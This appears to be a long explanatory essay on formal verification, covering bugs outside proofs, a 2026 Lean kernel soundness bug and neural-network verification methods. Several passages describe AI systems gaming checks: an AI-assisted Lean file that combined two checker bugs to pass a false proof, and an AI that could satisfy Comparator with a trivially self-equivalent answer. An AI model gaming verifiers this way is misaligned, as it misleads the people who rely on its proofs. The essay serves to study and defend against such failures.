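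Bai and colleagues used this method to expand the tests in the benchmark Verina more than 83-fold, for $58.89 in computing costs. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 69% on the original tests to 44% on the new ones, while its score for writing programs fell from 97% to 86%. The comparison suggests that a model that can write a correct program often can't state exactly what makes it correct. OpenAI has since released better models, which may score higher.

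### When the model differs from the machine

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence about failures in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. A distributed system runs on several servers that must stay consistent even when messages get lost or servers crash. The researchers studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, ran the systems under a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the file system, and checked whether each bug in one system also existed in the others. They spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

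They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes or returns wrong data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A request can take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The proof relies on assumptions about this code's behavior, and all 11 bugs violated such an assumption. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. The network can deliver a request in pieces, and when it did, the server crashed trying to interpret the first piece. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of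 an old update could overwrite newer data.

Another bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command after a line break in the name of the data it was requesting. The server carried out both commands, and later requests got the wrong answers.

The zero in the last row is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature unverified systems. They warn against generalising too far from three research prototypes and 16 bugs. But a later experiment on a very different program had a similar result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip, the verified compression library, without telling it about the proofs. In 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the library's Lean code. It did find a crash in the unverified part that reads ZIP archives, and a buffer overflow in Lean's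 runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

The overflow is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it computed that sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round at 2⁶⁴. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1. The sum then wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. Lean's proofs about programs treat the runtime as correct, so no proof about lean-zip could have exposed the bug.

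When a proof is about source code, the compiler is also part of the trusted base. In 2011 researchers used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. They also tested CompCert and, as kirancodes recounts, found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

Some formal models misdescribe the program they are meant to represent. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a widely used database that coordinates its servers with a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description of Raft in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

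Even an accurate model can become outdated. Computer Things points out that a program's environment can change long after its proof and release, so verifying it once is not enough.

Most models also leave out time. Suppose a program compares a password with a guess, one letter at a time, and stops at the first wrong letter. It can provably give the right answer for every guess and still leak the password, because a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses for a password of eight lower-case letters, instead of up to 209 billion. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit a subtler leak, caused by instructions that a processor runs before establishing whether they are needed and then cancels. The cancelled instructions leave traces in the processor's fast memory, which another program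 can detect by timing its own reads. seL4's proof that information does not flow between separated programs doesn't cover such timing channels.

Nearly all models assume that the hardware works. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel tested what happens when it doesn't. Java's rules are supposed to stop an untrusted program from reaching memory that doesn't belong to it. They wrote a Java program that obeyed every rule and filled the memory with carefully arranged data. If a single bit of that data flipped, the program had about a 70% chance of taking over the Java system. They caused the flips by heating the memory. They noted that the attack also applies to proof-carrying code, because the proof holds only for a machine whose memory never changes by itself.

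### A false proof that Lean accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with the help of AI, that contained an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anyone who can prove False in Lean can prove every other statement.

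The bug concerned types that contain other types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list of smaller trees. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel translates such a type into a simpler auxiliary one before checking it. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared in the translation, and the kernel never checked the term supplied for it. Someone could insert a term that broke the rules of the logic and derive False from it. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad term, so the file bypassed it with metaprogramming, in which a program builds Lean declarations and sends them straight to the kernel.

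Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura declined because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad terms wherever they come from.

Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel missed. It accepted the file because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, but Kumar had used the older version. The false proof combined the two bugs by design. In the place that the official kernel didn't check, it put a term that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that this happened so soon after somebody reported nanoda's bug, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

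This weakens the usual argument for a second checker, which treats false proofs as if they were picked at random. If each of two checkers accepted one false proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. But an AI searching for any file that passes can combine two unrelated bugs in one file. De Moura expects more such cases, and commented on the bug that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

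In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, instead favors a smaller kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Isabelle constructs its data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake there can't make the logic inconsistent. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the July bug was in that code.

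De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's article, gives some evidence for the value of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-specialised AI system to search Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps a great deal, provided that users keep both up to date. Paulson's advice is compatible with this, because a smaller kernel gives an attacker fewer bugs to combine.

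By October Lean came with four extra kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain interpretation within set theory. False is not true in any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked its proof. The theorem doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs to run, and a bug in either could make it accept a bad proof. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

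Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so checking most proofs a second time now takes little time.

### What to ask about an AI-written proof

A correct kernel is of no use if the theorem it checks is the wrong one. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends four questions for anyone who wants to rely on a Lean proof, particularly one by an AI system:

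1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

For the first question, the post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because it causes no error.

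Some statements depend on so many definitions that reading them takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and according to the Xena post, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them. In other cases, the Lean code released with a paper doesn't state the paper's main result. This is true of around 38 of the roughly 290 mathematics papers for which OpenAI released Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated their main results.

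Lean code can also prove a paper's theorem without confirming the paper's argument. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof establishes its own formal statement, but it doesn't verify the steps in the written proof.

The reviewer's computer ran out of memory compiling Claude's 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend the reviewer a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Compiling someone else's Lean code can also run arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files, so the reviewer used a sandbox.

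Checking which axioms a theorem depends on can reveal an unfinished proof. A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the unproved statement as an axiom. According to Lean's manual, the editor shows tick marks beside a theorem even if it depends on an unfinished one elsewhere. A separate command lists every axiom the theorem depends on, and the list should contain no axioms other than three standard ones. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in Lean's text-handling code to get tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines, although the kernel was not at fault.

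Lean's *Comparator* tool automates much of this. The user writes the theorem in one file, and the untrusted author supplies a second file with the theorem and its proof. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, exports the result, and confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files, so the author can't quietly redefine a word in the theorem. It then checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel, and through nanoda if the user asks for it. By itself, Comparator couldn't stop a false proof from exploiting the July bug, as Lean (2026) warned in its release notes.

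Comparator also can't check whether an answer is useful. Suppose a user asks an AI to fill in X, which should be "true" or "false", and to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X. The AI can define X as the Riemann hypothesis and prove in one line that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so according to its documentation, someone should review every answer of this kind.

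*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, applied the Xena Project's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the other files depended on an axiom that their web pages didn't list. Thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved, which was the most common fault in this small sample and one that only a reader could find.

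### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about the value of such proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis observed that many published mathematical proofs turn out to be wrong, and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, teaching it, simplifying its proof and using it in other work. They argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

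They also considered a future in which a computer checks the program and prints "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program is formally correct, but not how far to rely on it or the limits within which it will work. They were alarmed that the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs shouldn't have any.

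The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that no vote can change this. Machine checking supports Lamport on that point, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis are still right about specifications. In the Signal project, for example, confidence in the definition of secrecy has to come from people who study, criticise and use it. Lean's kernel benefits from the same process. Kumar, Gopinathan and the Lean developers exposed and fixed the July bug within three days because many people were examining each other's work.

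The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, because the abstract machine does whatever its definition requires. A physical computer is a causal system, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. For example, `x := x + 1` increases x by definition on the abstract machine, but the claim that it does so on a physical computer is a prediction about circuits, which heat or a manufacturing fault can make false.

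Fetzer's article caused an angry dispute. Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, condemned it in a letter to the journal and objected that Fetzer had attacked a claim they didn't make. Researchers in the field already knew that proofs are about models. Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about a microprocessor called Viper, wrote soon afterwards that logical reasoning can't apply to a physical device or an intention.

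Fetzer was right about the logic, and machine checking has not changed it. Machine checking makes the step from definitions to theorem extremely reliable, but the step from the model to the machine still rests on evidence. His argument gives little reason to avoid verification, though. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge from a mathematical model of steel, and the calculation is worth doing because tests have shown that the model is accurate. Verifying software is worthwhile for the same reason when the processor's manufacturer has tested it thoroughly against its published instruction set. The case for verification is much weaker where nobody has a tested model, as with people or living cells.

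### "Verified" and "verified to do what?"

Keles urges people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say instead that they have verified property X of program Y. When experts spent years on each proof, readers could assume the theorem was worth proving, because the researchers' reputations depended on it and other experts reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine.

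He also thinks that people can judge a bug report more easily than a proof. Anyone can check a bug report by trying the one input it describes, but a proof covers all inputs, so a single mistake in the definitions can undermine the whole claim. He doubts that some software, such as a user interface, has a complete definition of "correct", although one can still prove particular facts about it.

Even so, verified software may still be much safer than unverified software. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in components that typically had a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the systems relied on. Knowing where to look, the researchers built a testing toolkit for those components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Unverified software has no proof to narrow the search, so a bug could be on any line.

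This defence is persuasive where the unproved part is small and somebody has examined it. It fails if an AI system wrote the specification, the model and the proof, and nobody read the specification or the model. Keles's wording helps readers tell the two cases apart. "No input under 64 MB crashes this RISC-V program" is about as easy to write as "this library is verified", and much harder to misread.

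## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Naming the program and the property is harder when the program is a neural network, because most of the program is numbers. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c runs Meta's Llama 2 language models with about 700 lines of C. The smallest of those models has about seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A proof that the C code never crashes and does the arithmetic correctly would be useful. But the same code can run a model trained to help people or one trained to deceive them. Because the difference between those models is in their weights, a proof about the code can't show which one is running.

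A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows this on a small scale:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are the 1s and −1s that multiply the inputs and the outputs of the two ReLU units. When both units receive positive numbers, y equals 2x₂. If training had changed the minus sign between the two units to a plus, y would equal 2x₁ for the same inputs, although the program that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU would be the same.

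Cryptographers can prove that somebody ran a particular network correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces such a proof for the language model GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. The proof is about 101 kilobytes. A customer could use one to check that a company ran the model it charged for. But the proof doesn't show whether the model's output is true or harmless, which would require proving a theorem about the weights.

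### Local robustness

Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as an ostrich, an example that Galois' *Formal methods + AI* uses to explain why testing such networks is not enough. Local robustness rules this out near a chosen input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe it as the property that researchers study most. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to input x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

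for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x)

Usually "within ε" means that each number in the input may change by at most ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits.

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be right, because the definition only compares the network's outputs with each other. A network that labels every image "dog" is locally robust everywhere. Any network that uses two labels isn't robust at some inputs, because the label must change somewhere between an input with one label and an input with the other. Researchers therefore prove robustness at particular inputs, such as a hundred test images, and these proofs don't cover new photographs.

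### Exact search

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the techniques of SMT solvers into an exact method for verifying networks of ReLU units. Each unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can decide whether it violates the property. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, so Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first ignores the connection between each unit's input and output, solves the easier problem, and then repairs the units whose inputs and outputs are inconsistent. It splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

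Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a set limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This specification is more useful than local robustness because it covers a range of flight situations and refers to what the network is for.

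The first attempts took between seconds and days for each property, and some never finished, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

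No method is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by showing that a network can encode any problem in 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test that clause:

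ReLU(B − A − C)

The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such unit for each clause, and a few extra units can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Some valid input makes the total 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

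NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report on VNN-COMP, a competition that includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis provided a stronger argument that verification is hard. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT needs exponential time, which implies that some forms of network verification do too. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month, so lower bounds that assumed it are now unsupported, although some may still be true. The proof that verification is NP-complete doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because its encoding works however fast 3-SAT can be solved. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't automatically speed up verification, because translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger, which may cancel the gain.

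### Bounding the output

Most leading tools start with a method that takes less computation than exact search. They compute a range that is certain to contain the output, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs, and check whether everything in the range is acceptable.

For the two-unit network at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with ε = 0.1, the allowed inputs have x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. If the label is "safe" whenever y is at least −0.3, the chosen input is labeled "safe" because y is 0 there. Local robustness then requires y ≥ −0.3 for all the allowed inputs.

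Interval bounds treat each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [0.8, 1.2], and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The smallest difference between two numbers in that interval is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and the largest is 0.4, so y lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. This range extends below −0.3, so the proof fails.

The failure is a false alarm, because the first sum reaches 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.9, while the second reaches 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.1. Intervals lose the information that both sums contain the same x₁.

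Linear bounds keep that information by expressing the output as a formula in the inputs. Here both units stay active, so

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

and y lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. This is the true range, and it proves that y is at least −0.3.

The formula was exact only because ReLU changed nothing. If a unit's input z can be negative or positive, from l to u, a method called CROWN encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

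λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. For example, keep ε = 0.1 but move the chosen input to x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0. Now x₁ lies in [0, 0.2], and the input to each unit lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. The upper line for the second unit is 0.75z + 0.075. Using λ = 1 for the first unit gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075

which is never below −0.25. The slope λ = 0.75 does better, because x₁ cancels out and leaves y ≥ 1.5x₂ − 0.075, which is never below −0.225. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

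The true minimum is −0.2. If the specification required y ≥ −0.21, no choice of slope would prove it. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases, here by whether the second unit's input, x₁ − x₂, is negative. If it is, the second unit gives 0, so y can't be negative. Otherwise the second unit gives exactly x₁ − x₂ and the first gives at least x₁ + x₂, so y is at least 2x₂, which is never below −0.2. Both cases satisfy the requirement.

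| Method | Proved lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −0.25 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.225 |
| Linear bounds and one split | −0.2, the true minimum |

Bounds alone are sound but not complete. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Each split can double the number of cases, but a tool splits only where the bounds are too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also note that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

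### What the best tools can verify

The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won VNN-COMP in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the programming tool Claude Code. AI can therefore reduce the work of building a verifier as well as writing proofs.

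The results for six of the 24 groups of problems show how much difficulty varies:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about collision advice | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
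| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to selected pixels | 18 of 18 |

A larger network is not always harder to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner settled every problem about VGG-16. In some of those problems, only one pixel can change, which may leave most units in the same state and so keep the linear bounds tight. The bounds loosen as the number of units that could be either active or inactive grows.

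The 94% applies to a selected set of problems, so it does not estimate the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Entrants vote on which groups of problems belong in the main track, and the people who propose a group choose its problems. For several groups they removed the easy problems, which lowers the score. However, developers trained many of the networks to be unusually easy to verify, which raises it.

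That training makes networks less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed some of the best available image classifiers of this kind. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it labels 66% correctly even when each colour value changes by up to two steps out of 255. For changes of up to eight steps, Kaulen had to use a different network, which labels only 57% correctly, and the tool could prove this robustness for 35%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same images correctly. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, the tool ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems about the six classifiers.

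The verifiers are part of the trusted base, and they make mistakes. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be right, but the competition results can't confirm it, because the people who built this group had removed the problems with known counterexamples, and a tool that always answered "proved" would also get full marks. The organisers want to eventually require a checkable proof with every positive answer. Users would then need to trust a small proof checker instead of the verifier.

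Many verification methods assume real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. A counterexample very close to the boundary may therefore be valid on one machine and not on another. The midpoint formula in binary search can have a similar mismatch between the numbers in the theorem and those in the running program.

### Transformers

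Large language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the networks that Reluplex handled. A ReLU network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed weight. In a transformer, the attention mechanism calculates how much each word influences the others by multiplying two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds for such products. Suppose q and k both lie in [−1, 1]. Two simple upper bounds for their product are

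q × k ≤ q − k + 1 and q × k ≤ k − q + 1

When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first formula gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. When q = −1 and k = 1, the first formula is exact and the second is loose. An earlier method always used the same formula. Liu and colleagues blend the two formulas and use an optimiser to set the proportions for each product.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models had one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model. For each of 1,400 problems, the researchers looked for the largest change to one word that provably leaves the classification the same. In six-layer models, the new method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But these changes are small shifts in the list of numbers that represents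 the word, and the range covered by the proof may not include a synonym. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

A claim about everything a chatbot might receive covers far more inputs than a claim about one word in one review. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model on chosen inputs may have to try them all. A verifier can avoid this only by using the model's structure.

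Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating a transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states that researchers already know how to analyse. Their method covers a one-layer transformer and requires a table of the model's outputs for every pair of strings up to some length. With 100,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, the table would have about 10²⁰ entries, so the method would need a much smaller vocabulary or a way to fill in only part of the table.

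Frontier models are far larger than any network in these experiments. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the competition's larger vision transformer.

Memory limits account for some of this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with about a billion weights in its main layer, which took 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one processor. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. But in deeper networks, their method had to replace some linear bounds with interval bounds to avoid constant communication between the processors. This moved the computed bounds by as much as 792 in a six-layer network, but by less than a millionth in a two-layer network.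 A second method divided only the stored weights. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%. More hardware can therefore solve the memory problem, but it can't stop the bounds from becoming looser with every layer.

### Properties nobody can state

Even an unlimited verifier would need a specification. Galois, a formal methods company, gives the example of a network that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. The input is a grid of pixel values, so the specification would have to define which grids show stop signs. People train networks for this task because nobody can write that definition. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled.

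It is harder to specify formally that a model's answer is honest than that an image shows a stop sign. The specification would have to define which answers are honest for every possible prompt. An honest answer matches what the speaker believes, so the specification would also have to identify the model's beliefs in its weights or internal activity. Researchers have no agreed definition of a belief in a neural network. Requiring true answers instead of honest ones removes that problem, but it requires a formal account of every fact the model might discuss.

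Whether a network "never helps build a weapon" depends on events outside the network. The same paragraph of chemistry might help a student pass an exam and help someone else make a poison. An answer can also be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with answers to other questions, perhaps from a different model.

One could make such a property formal by training a second network, J, to judge answers, and then proving

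for every prompt p, J(f(p)) = "acceptable"

This statement is precise, but a model that writes dangerous instructions as poems still satisfies it if J fails to flag them. If J is trustworthy, filtering the model's answers through J, as Melo and colleagues suggest, gives much the same protection without a proof.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show how far current specifications are from the properties people care about. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because developers may be legally required to make a chatbot answer that question truthfully. A separate network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. For each question, the benchmark uses the smallest box around the points for a set of generated rephrasings, and requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box. Across this classifier and a similar one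 for medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. Someone can also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the network that produces the 30 numbers, and they don't show that the chatbot tells the truth once the classifier has recognised the question.

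### Compact proofs from understanding a network

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it has learned. If they know the algorithm, they may be able to write a much shorter proof, just as the invariant of Hoare's division routine replaces a list of all the numbers the routine might divide.

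In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Unlike local robustness, accuracy here covers all possible lists and depends on which answer is correct.

The simplest proof runs the network on every list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network has learned to give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Roughly speaking, the proof has to establish that each number gets enough more attention than any smaller one, and that the copying works. It can do this by comparing numbers a few at a time, without going through whole lists.

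Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 separate training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding led to better bounds. Interpretability researchers can therefore test an explanation of a network by trying to base a proof on it, because a wrong explanation, even a plausible one, is unlikely to lead to a short proof of a strong bound.

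The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Trained weights never match a simple algorithm exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose 100 such errors can each change the output by up to 0.01. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1 or less. Without a proof that they cancel, the bound must be 1. In a network with many layers, these worst cases compound until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as a key challenge for the method.

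A follow-up by Wilson Wu and colleagues, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), studied networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. But five objects have only 120 arrangements, so a computer can check all 14,400 pairs in moments. The method would be most valuable where checking every input is impossible, and neither experiment tested it there. Both tasks also have an exact definition of the right answer, unlike most of what a language model does.

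### Turning what a network has learned into code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying only verified code extracted from large networks, so that nothing has to be proved about the networks themselves. They argue that networks are powerful because training can improve them through many small adjustments, which matters only during learning. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as well.

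*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) illustrates the plan with a hypothetical example. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the method as code and verify the code, rather than send him up to steer the rocket.

The plan's great strength is that nobody has to trust the network, just as nobody has to trust the source of a proof that has been checked. The code doesn't even have to match what the network does internally.

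Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. The first is to have a language model write it, which already works for many well-defined tasks. One example is the compression library that Claude wrote in Lean, which runs without Claude.

The second way is to have another AI system extract the algorithm from a trained network's weights. Eric Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested a version of this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their program, MIPS, converted each network into a machine with a finite number of states and then looked for a short formula that described the machine. It recovered working Python code for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing code directly. GPT-4 is an old model, so the comparison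 is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment shows that automatic extraction is possible when a small network has learned a short algorithm.

Nobody knows whether a short program exists for most of what large networks do. Anyone can write out a large network's multiplications and additions in C, but the resulting program would have a trillion constants and be no easier to verify than the network. Extracting a program from a network helps only if it finds structure that makes the program easier to reason about. Extraction can probably find such structure for sorting or orbital mechanics, but recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter may depend on millions of small regularities with no simpler description.

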